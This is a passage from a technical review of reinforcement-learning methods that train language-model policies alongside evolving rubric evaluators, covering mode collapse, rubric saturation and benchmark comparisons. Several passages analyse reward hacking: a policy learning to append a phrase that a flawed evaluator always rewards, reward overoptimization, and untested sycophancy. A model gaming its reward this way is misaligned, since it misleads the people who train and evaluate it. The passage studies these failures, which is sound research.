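Some of the replacement criteria also stopped distinguishing between scripts. At least one script had earlier lost marks on each of 846 criteria that were still in use, unchanged, in the second pass through the data. In that pass, all eight new scripts got full marks on 207 of them, about a quarter.

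### Why maximizing reward narrows the answers

A better rubric can separate good answers from bad ones, but the policy may still settle on one of several equally good forms. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual training objective leads to this even with a KL penalty. At the optimum, the odds between two answers are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

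When the scores are equal, the exponential is 1, so the odds are the same as in the reference policy for any $\beta$.

Suppose a question about a burn has two equally good answers, a list and a short paragraph, and both score 1. The reference policy writes the list 30% of the time and the paragraph 2% of the time. The rest of its answers are bad and score 0.

| | List | Paragraph | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
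| Reference policy | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Optimum at $\beta=1$ | 52.6% | 3.5% | 43.9% |
| Optimum at $\beta=0.1$ | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.01% |

The list is 15 times as likely as the paragraph in every row. Weakening the penalty removes the bad answers but doesn't change that ratio. "Designed to mode collapse" is a little strong for this case, since the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between the good answers.

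The description fits better when the scores differ slightly. At $\beta=0.001$, the value used in EvoLM and RACE, a lead of 0.01 for the list raises its odds from 15 to 1 to about 330,000 to 1. If the paragraph leads by 0.01 instead, the odds are almost 1,500 to 1 in its favor. A judge can easily get a score wrong by 0.01, which would be enough to decide which form survives.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows only that every answer the reference model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. A paragraph that appears once in 330,000 answers meets that condition, but hardly any user would see it.

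Training can also narrow the answers more than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to print either 1 or 2 at random and gave both the same reward. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up printing only one number. Most settled on 1, which was more likely at the start. The runs that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum, which preserves the starting odds when rewards are equal.

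Variety is probably lost because a policy reinforces only the answers it happens to write. In the burn example, 85% of groups of eight would contain no paragraph. In a simple model with one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty, the gradient for each answer is its probability times its score minus the average score, where the average is 0.32 and the subtraction is done first. The gradient is 0.204 for the list and 0.014 for the paragraph. One step of size 1 raises the odds of the list over the paragraph from 15 to 1 to about 18 to 1, and the next step widens the gap by more because the list is now more common.

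*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a toy experiment with three correct outputs, in which GRPO concentrated on the one that was most likely at the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate to maximizing average reward itself, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Initially, the paragraph would earn 50 and the list 3.3, which cancels the list's advantage from appearing more often.

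The same narrowing occurs on harder problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions, such as coloring a graph, where a program identifies which solution a model gave. They measured the probability that two correct answers to a problem use different solutions. After reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B, this probability fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five kinds of problem. The model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

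Those rewards only distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A saturated rubric likewise doesn't distinguish between answers that pass, so the result probably applies here too, although a rubric that keeps distinguishing answers in new ways might slow the loss of variety.

### How rubrics narrow

In the rerun of EvoLM, redundancy showed no upward trend, so alternation doesn't seem to make individual rubrics more repetitive, but it doesn't eliminate repetition either. The check compared criteria only within each rubric, so it would miss a criterion like "well-organized" that recurs across many prompts and rewards the same template each time.

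EvoRubric's stored criteria did become more repetitive. For 20 medical prompts, Guan and colleagues had annotators count the valid criteria that covered something missing from both the base rubric and the other stored criteria. With the 8B model, the share of such criteria fell from 89% (165 of 185) after the first pass through the data to 75% (118 of 157) after the fourth. With the 14B model, it fell from 92% to 76%.

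Few of the criteria were wrong. In the 8B model's final lists, 31 criteria, about a fifth of the total, were valid but added nothing new, compared with a tenth after the first pass. Some decline in variety is natural, because the system removes criteria that all answers meet and a stronger policy leaves fewer obvious differences to describe. Guan and colleagues didn't test whether the repetition affected the answers.

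Overlapping criteria also distort the weights. If a rubric gives 0.4 to running water and 0.2 to each of three versions of "see a doctor", an answer loses 0.6 for leaving out the doctor but only 0.4 for leaving out the water. A single criterion can also dominate without any duplicates, which is reasonable when it states the answer to a math problem. But in EvoLM's writing task, the heavy weight on formatting and keywords leaves little reward for other differences between texts.

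A generator might also drift toward the subjects it trains on. Ding and colleagues warn that an unmonitored evaluator could start to favor narrow or domain-specific criteria. The safety scores of their generator trained without reference rubrics are weak evidence of such drift, because the model scored even higher before reinforcement learning.

Another of their results fits poorly with medical specialization. A model answering HealthBench questions earned 24.7% of the points with this generator's rubrics as guidance and 26.3% with the untrained generator's. A more direct test would count how often medical criteria, such as advice to consult a professional, appear in rubrics for coding or travel questions before and after training.

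### Which remedies preserve variety

Most remedies proposed for co-evolution have evidence from benchmark scores but not from measurements of variety.

| Remedy | Measured effect on variety | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity reward for rubrics, by Ding and colleagues | None reported | Lower without the reward |
| Memory of past criteria, by Guan and colleagues | None reported | 2.9 points lower on HealthBench without it |
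| Veto on new criteria, by Guan and colleagues | Duplicates are 1.3% of criteria with it, 7.8% without | 2.0 points lower on HealthBench without it |
| Filtering of groups, in RACE | None reported | 2.2 points lower on average without it |
| Replacement of saturated criteria, in *RARE* | Scores differ again in 78.2% of cases | Up to 3.8 points above fixed rubrics |
| Adjusted rewards, by GX-Chen and colleagues | Mixed | Higher on a separate reward model |
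| Replay of distinct solutions, by d'Aliberti and colleagues | 1.9 times the effective number of solutions | 90% higher rate of success within eight attempts |

The missing measurements matter because a model can score well despite a severe loss of variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled GPT-5.6 Sol eight times on each of 128 graph-coloring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but in 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem, both used the same coloring. RACE already computes the similarity of answers in the groups it sets aside, so extending this to every group and reporting the results would take little extra work.

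GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward so that every answer above a quality threshold is equally likely at the optimum. In the burn example at $\beta=0.001$, adding only 0.0027 to the paragraph's reward would cancel the list's higher starting probability. With this adjustment, many runs on the task of printing 1 or 2 kept producing both numbers about equally often. On the chat prompts, one version raised the average number of distinct answers from 4.0 to 4.6, but variety in meaning was 0.193, the same as with GRPO and below the untrained model's 0.220.

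The replay method stores the first correct example of each solution and keeps training on all stored examples with equal weight, regardless of how often the policy found each solution. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead weighted each example by how often the policy had found that solution, the policy retained about 0.6 fewer solutions per graph-coloring problem.

In tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, stronger KL penalties preserved more variety but usually lowered accuracy. The exceptions were two kinds of problem where the starting model was already varied enough for the penalty to do better than replay. A penalty can preserve only the variety already in the reference model, while replay can keep a solution that was rare at the start, as long as the policy produces it at least once.

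Replay would be harder to use with rubrics. It relies on a program that checks whether an answer is correct and whether it differs from the stored ones. With open-ended advice, a fallible judge would have to make both decisions. If the judge passed an answer that recommends butter for a burn, replay would store it as a distinct solution and keep training the policy to write it.

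## Comparisons with fixed evaluators

Researchers rarely measure variety, but nearly all compare benchmark scores, and most of the evidence for co-evolution comes from those comparisons. The comparisons use several kinds of baseline, and co-evolution can beat some of them for reasons unrelated to updating the evaluator during training.

| Fixed evaluator | What else differs from co-evolution | Tested with |
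|---|---|---|
| Rubrics written before training | Who writes the rubrics, whether the writer gets any training, and sometimes whether it sees the policy's answers | DynamicRubric, EvoRubric, EvoRubrics |
| Rubrics from an untrained generator | Whether the generator gets any training | EvoLM, EvoRubric |
| A generator trained first, then frozen | Ideally nothing | EvoLM |
| An outdated generator kept in use midway | Ideally nothing | DynamicRubric |

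Testing whether the evaluator has to keep changing requires a comparison with a trained rubric generator that is either frozen or outdated. An improvement over a static rubric could simply mean that a trained rubric generator is better than an untrained one.

### A generator trained first and then frozen

In the most direct test, Li and colleagues trained the rubric generator while the policy stayed fixed, then froze the generator and trained the policy on its rubrics for 500 steps. They did this once with each of two kinds of preference pairs. The table compares the results with EvoLM and with other evaluators for the same policy, Qwen3-8B.

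| Evaluator | Policy average, twelve benchmarks | Evaluator accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EvoLM, updated during training | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| Frozen generator, pairs written with and without a rubric | 68.3 | 46.0 |
| Frozen generator, pairs from guessed questions | 68.0 | 47.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B as generator | 67.5 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 as generator | 66.7 | 36.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 59.7 | 86.4 |

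EvoLM scores 1.0 point higher than the better frozen generator and 1.8 points higher than the untrained generator. These gaps are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues give no score for Qwen3-8B before training. (The policy in the "untrained" row was trained for 500 steps; only its rubric generator was untrained.) EvoLM might have raised the starting score by 2 points or by 20, and the reward model might have improved the policy only slightly or made it worse.

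The lead over the frozen generators also comes from two changes at once. EvoLM's main run used temporal contrast, which pairs newer answers with older ones and so needs a policy that changes. The frozen generators had to train on other pairs. Li and colleagues also ran EvoLM with those other pairs, and it averaged 68.6 with either kind. When the pairs were the same, updating the generator during training raised the average by only 0.3 or 0.6 points.

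Co-evolution could also explain the rest, since temporal contrast depends on a changing policy. But Li and colleagues didn't test the alternative of training a generator on stored answers from an earlier run and then freezing it.

EvoLM's lead looks less general on individual benchmarks. It beat the better frozen generator on six benchmarks and lost on the other six. Its lead comes entirely from the coding test HumanEval+ (86.2 against 80.2) and AlpacaEval (42.2 against 35.1). On the other ten, EvoLM averages 70.3 and the frozen generator 70.4.

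EvoLM's overall lead over the policy trained with untrained rubrics comes from two coding tests, and it trails on the other ten tests combined. On AlpacaEval, the only one of the twelve that tests open-ended writing, EvoLM scores 42.2, below the 45.9 that the policy reached with untrained rubrics and the 45.5 it reached with GPT-4.1's. This is a concern because the method is meant for tasks without answer keys.

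### How much the score moves anyway

Li and colleagues do not report how much their results vary across repeated runs, so the best guide to chance variation is how much the average shifts when they keep the method but change a detail.

| Detail changed in EvoLM | Range of policy averages |
|---|---|
| Size of the judge, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | 66.5 to 69.3 |
| Source of the preference pairs | 67.8 to 69.3 |
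| Instructions and reward for writing rubrics | 66.9 to 69.5 |
| Interval between older and newer answers | 68.6 to 69.3 |
| Five judges, combined in five ways | 66.2 to 67.7 |

The policy's score doesn't rise or fall steadily with judge size, which suggests that a good part of the variation is due to chance. Co-evolution's lead over a frozen generator is well within that variation.

Li and colleagues trained 24 co-evolving versions of Qwen3-8B besides the main one, including the runs with other phase lengths and with two separate models. These versions average 67.9, slightly below the scores with either frozen generator. Without the five versions that use several judges, the average is 68.2. Seven of the 24 scored lower than the policy trained with rubrics from an untrained generator.

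Some versions, such as the one with the smallest judge, were always likely to do badly. Still, the main configuration has the best or nearly the best score in almost every group. If Li and colleagues chose it partly because of those scores, some of its lead is due to luck, and the frozen generator had only two chances to benefit in the same way.

Only one version beat the main configuration, scoring 69.5. It used the all-or-nothing reward with no bonus for a valid format, and by the end only 23% of its rubrics were valid. This doesn't prove that rubrics don't matter, because a judge can often interpret a malformed one. But this run should not have scored highest if better rubrics were what raised the policy's score.

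Other model families give mixed results. With OLMo-3-7B, co-evolution averaged 64.0 and training with an untrained generator averaged 63.9. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 43.8 and 42.2, but most of that gap comes from AlpacaEval, where the policy trained with the untrained generator fell to 0.2%. Co-evolution also raised Llama's score on one instruction-following test by 25 points and lowered its score on the knowledge test MMLU by 20, so the average is not very informative.

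The fixed baselines also used less compute. Every policy trained for 500 steps, but EvoLM had another 500 steps of rubric training, which tripled the amount of grading. Because EvoLM's two roles share weights, the model that writes the answers also received twice as many updates. The extra updates probably made little difference, since two separate models reached the same average. Nobody has checked how the fixed baselines would perform with three times as much grading.

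Li and colleagues also compare EvoLM with RLCER, which uses correct final answers to choose its criteria and averaged 66.7. They trained RLCER only on math problems, but trained EvoLM on 271,000 prompts covering chat, code, science and more. So the 2.6-point gap doesn't show that labels from inside the training loop work better than correctness labels.

### Keeping an outdated generator

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports an experiment in which part of the loop stops updating midway. The researchers trained a first generator on answers from the original Qwen3-8B policy, then trained the policy with that generator. They split the next round in two places.

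They trained the generator further, either on the original policy's answers or on the updated policy's. The updated policy's answers gave larger gains on the evaluator benchmarks, while more training on the original policy's answers sometimes made the generator worse. They also trained the policy further, either with the first generator or with a second one that had learned from the updated policy's answers. The policy improved on all four writing benchmarks with the second generator and improved less with the first.

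This result bears more directly on the central claim than anything in EvoLM's comparisons, because an evaluator that was good enough in one round became less useful in the next. However, the researchers plot the differences without discussing their size, and they report no fair control for the policy half of the experiment. The second generator had trained on newer answers, but it had also trained for longer. A fair control would train the policy with the generator that got the same extra training on old answers. The researchers tested that generator's accuracy but don't report training a policy with it. The experiment also covers only two rounds, so it can't show whether the advantage grows or fades.

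### Larger leads over static rubrics

The leads over static rubrics are much bigger. All policies in the table start as Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges their answers. A 235-billion-parameter model generates the static rubrics from the prompts alone.

| Evaluator used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
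| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
| Static rubrics, 235B writer | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric, 8B generator | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

The 8.6-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is unlikely to be noise, and it grew to 13.0 points when the researchers had GPT-4.1 judge the same policies. Neither test judge applied the rubrics in training, so the policy could not learn the judges' particular weaknesses.

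The cause of the 8.6-point lead is less clear. DynamicRubric's generator reads all eight answers before writing, learns from ranked lists of answers, and keeps training as the policy changes. The static writer does none of this. The paper tests an untrained Qwen3-8B generator that reads the answers, but only on evaluator benchmarks, where it did poorly, and never uses one to train a policy. Shao and colleagues found with DR Tulu that even an untrained writer gains a lot from comparing answers side by side, so reading the answers together may explain a good share of the lead.

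DynamicRubric also uses more compute. Training its policy took 3.0 times as many GPU hours as training with a simple rule as the reward. The ratio was 2.5 for static rubrics, not counting the work of writing them, and 2.2 and 2.4 for the two reward models. These figures cover policy training, so they apparently exclude training the generator. The paper's claim that DynamicRubric has lower overhead than larger reward models is true for the minimum number of GPUs, but mostly not for total GPU hours.

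Guan and colleagues ran the most careful benchmark comparison. They ran every training method with three random seeds. An open OpenAI model graded the answers during training, and a Claude model judged the test answers. The table gives averages over five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science.

| Evaluator | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Static rubrics | 52.90 | 59.05 |
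| New criteria from an untrained generator | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Adding new criteria from an untrained generator throughout training improved on static rubrics by only 0.29 points with the smaller model and 0.02 with the larger. Training the policy to write the rubrics as well added about 3 more points with the smaller model and about 2 with the larger. The ablation that removed the reward for rubric writing also suggests that this training matters, since it scored 3.6 points lower on HealthBench despite keeping the veto and the stored criteria.

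EvoRubric's gain is better supported on HealthBench than on LLMEval-Med. For Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, EvoRubric leads the untrained generator by 5.6 points, and the standard deviation over seeds is below 1 for both. On LLMEval-Med, it leads static rubrics by 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with three seeds. When GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, at about $186 in fees per run, the policy scored 42.25 on HealthBench, 2.9 points below EvoRubric.

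EvoRubric's advantage was less clear to human annotators than in the test judge's scores. In the blind comparison on 50 medical prompts, the annotators rated EvoRubric's answer better overall on 21 prompts, and rated the answer from the policy with the untrained generator better on 14, with 15 ties. Against the GPT-4.1 version, EvoRubric won 24 to 19. Splits like these would be common if the policies were equally good. On factual correctness, the counts were 20 to 19 and 21 to 22, respectively. A sample of 50 could easily miss a modest improvement, but the benchmark gain clearly didn't produce a large improvement that medical annotators could see.

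Guan and colleagues did not test a generator that was trained first and then frozen. Their results are good evidence for training a generator, but they can't show that it has to train at the same time as the policy.

The same is true of EvoRubrics. Ding and colleagues report a large lead over fixed expert rubrics on HealthBench, but this evidence is also weaker because it comes from single runs, graded by the same judge used in training.

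EvoRubrics averages the policy's reward over four generated rubrics, while the baseline uses one fixed rubric per prompt. Averaging makes a reward less noisy even if no rubric improves. With four answers and four rubrics, the judge scores 16 combinations per prompt, and the policy writes 16 revised answers that also need grading. A baseline with four fixed rubrics per prompt would have been fairer.

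### A search engine with millions of users

Tencent has put a model trained with DynamicRubric into WeChat Search, where it writes answers to tens of millions of requests a day. According to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, the model produced statistically significant gains in search volume, time spent and positive user behavior over the previous model in an online test. The company keeps the figures confidential. The new model now handles all of this traffic.

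The deployment shows that the method works outside the lab and on a larger model. Judging by its name, WeChat's model has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The policies in the controlled comparisons all had between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

The comparison with the previous production model reveals much less about fixed evaluators, because the paper doesn't describe how Tencent trained that model. Statistical significance also means little at this scale. With ten million independent requests on each side, a rise from 50% to 50.05% in the share of satisfied users would be statistically significant. The reported measures are ambiguous as well. People may search more because they like the answers, or because the first answer didn't help.

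### RACE against EvoLM

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* reports that RACE, which switches phases based on the scores, averages 73.0 over eight benchmarks. The best baseline with a fixed evaluator averages 71.1. EvoLM, another co-evolution method that updates its evaluator, averages 71.3.

The RACE researchers almost certainly copied the baseline scores in that table from Li and colleagues. All 64 scores, eight for each of eight baselines, match the published ones to the decimal, and fresh training runs wouldn't reproduce them exactly. Copying is common and saves a lot of computing. The two papers also use the same starting model, training prompts and judge, but a small difference in how the two teams ran the tests could account for part of a 1.7-point lead.

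The paper gives an example of such a difference. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the usual procedure also checks the model's private reasoning, which can break a rule that the final answer follows. The RACE researchers therefore left IFEval out of the main table and scored only the final answers, for both RACE and their rerun of EvoLM. RACE got 78.2 and EvoLM 77.6. The rerun also has scores on four of the eight main benchmarks, where RACE leads by an average of 1.4 points. So the lead probably isn't due only to copied numbers, though it looks a little smaller when one team runs both methods.

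The comparison also depends on the choice of benchmarks, because RACE's eight leave out HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval, which gave EvoLM its lead over the frozen generators. On those eight, the better frozen generator averages 71.8 and EvoLM 71.3, but the RACE paper doesn't include that generator as a baseline. Li and colleagues' variant of EvoLM with a longer interval between older and newer answers averages 72.2, which would cut RACE's lead to 0.8. Choosing the best variant after seeing the results favors EvoLM, but RACE's settings were also tuned somewhat.

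The two papers report the same accuracy for EvoLM's rubrics on RewardBench 2, 46.0%, but different accuracies on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues report a JudgeBench average of 44.4%, while the RACE paper, using the same small judge, reports 32.2% for EvoLM and 35.0% for RACE. RACE's score is therefore lower than the 36.6% that Li and colleagues report for the untrained generator. The most likely explanation is that the RACE researchers ran JudgeBench themselves with a different procedure. If so, their comparison of RACE with EvoLM is fair, but neither score can be compared with Li and colleagues' results. RACE's lead on RewardBench 2 would then be open to doubt too, because the 46.0% may be another copied figure.

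### Why an accurate evaluator can train a weak policy

The Skywork reward model picks the best answer on RewardBench 2 far more often than EvoLM's rubrics do, but it trained the weakest policy in the comparison, which scored 56.4 on logic puzzles, compared with 82.3 for EvoLM's. In DynamicRubric's experiments, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model was also more accurate on JudgeBench than DynamicRubric's generator (66.0% compared with 57.4%), but the policy it trained scored below the untrained one on two of four benchmarks. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model was right only 52.1% of the time but trained a much better policy than Nemotron did.

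Part of the reason is that training is sensitive to whether an evaluator's mistakes have a pattern, and benchmarks only count the mistakes. Suppose an evaluator ranks pairs of answers about treating burns correctly only 55% of the time, and its errors are random. Over 1,000 comparisons between answers with and without running water, it will favor running water about 550 times. The chance that it favors the answers without running water more often is below one in 1,000, so a policy can learn from this evaluator, though slowly.

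An evaluator could rank 95% of stored pairs correctly but always give the higher score to an answer that ends with "this also covers when to seek medical help". Hardly any stored answers contain that line, so the flaw barely affects the benchmark result. But if a policy happens to produce the line during training, it gets a higher score every time, and soon all its answers include it.

This would explain why the untrained Qwen3-8B generator was so useful. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 26.2%, about the same as choosing at random among four answers, but the policy trained with it came within 1.8 points of EvoLM's.

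The benchmarks also differ from training in the answers being compared. Benchmark answers often come from different models and can vary a lot in quality, while in training the evaluator has to rank eight answers from one policy, which are usually much closer in quality. An evaluator might therefore do very well on the benchmarks and be nearly useless at ranking the training answers.

Li and colleagues attribute the reward model's failure to overoptimization, and they argue that static criteria can't adapt to a learning policy. Overoptimization is plausible, but they report only final scores, and the usual evidence would be a reward that keeps rising while benchmark scores fall. A stronger KL penalty might have helped, since EvoLM's coefficient is only 0.001. But DynamicRubric's coefficient is ten times higher, and training with the Nemotron model still produced a poor policy.

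The second part doesn't follow from their results. GPT-4.1 and the untrained and frozen rubric generators were as fixed as the reward model, and the policies trained with their rubrics scored between 66.7 and 68.3. Most of the 9.6-point gap between EvoLM and the reward model is therefore a difference between rubrics and reward models, and only about a point is a difference between changing and fixed evaluators.

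Li and colleagues suggest testing generators by how well their rubrics agree with experts' rubrics. On HealthBench, the small judge's rankings of answer pairs matched those from the expert rubrics 58.4% of the time with EvoLM's rubrics, 53.0% with the untrained generator's and 52.5% with GPT-4.1's. The policies' scores follow the same order, whereas RewardBench 2 puts GPT-4.1 ahead of the untrained generator. A test with only three generators has a one-in-six chance of matching that order by luck, so the idea needs testing with many more. The answers in this test also come from stored models, so it would miss a flaw that only shows up when a policy is being trained.

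### Honesty, flattery and harmful requests

None of these papers tests whether the trained policy is honest, flatters users by agreeing with their mistakes (sycophancy), or helps with harmful requests. Their benchmarks cover math, code, knowledge, instruction-following, writing and medical advice.

Guan and colleagues had human annotators compare the safety of medical answers. The annotators judged the jointly trained policy tied with the policy that used the untrained generator on 38 of 50 prompts, and with the one that used GPT-4.1 on 34. Guan and colleagues also instructed the frozen model that vets new criteria to reject any that reward agreement with a user's false premise, but they didn't measure whether this made the policy less sycophantic.

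With EvoLM's rubrics, the small judge chose the right answer on 43.5% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, up from 25.0% with the untrained generator's rubrics. The Skywork reward model chose it on 97.3%. Yet the policy trained with that reward model scored lower than EvoLM's on all twelve of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, though only slightly on some. They did not test how the policies respond to harmful requests, where the ranking might have been different.
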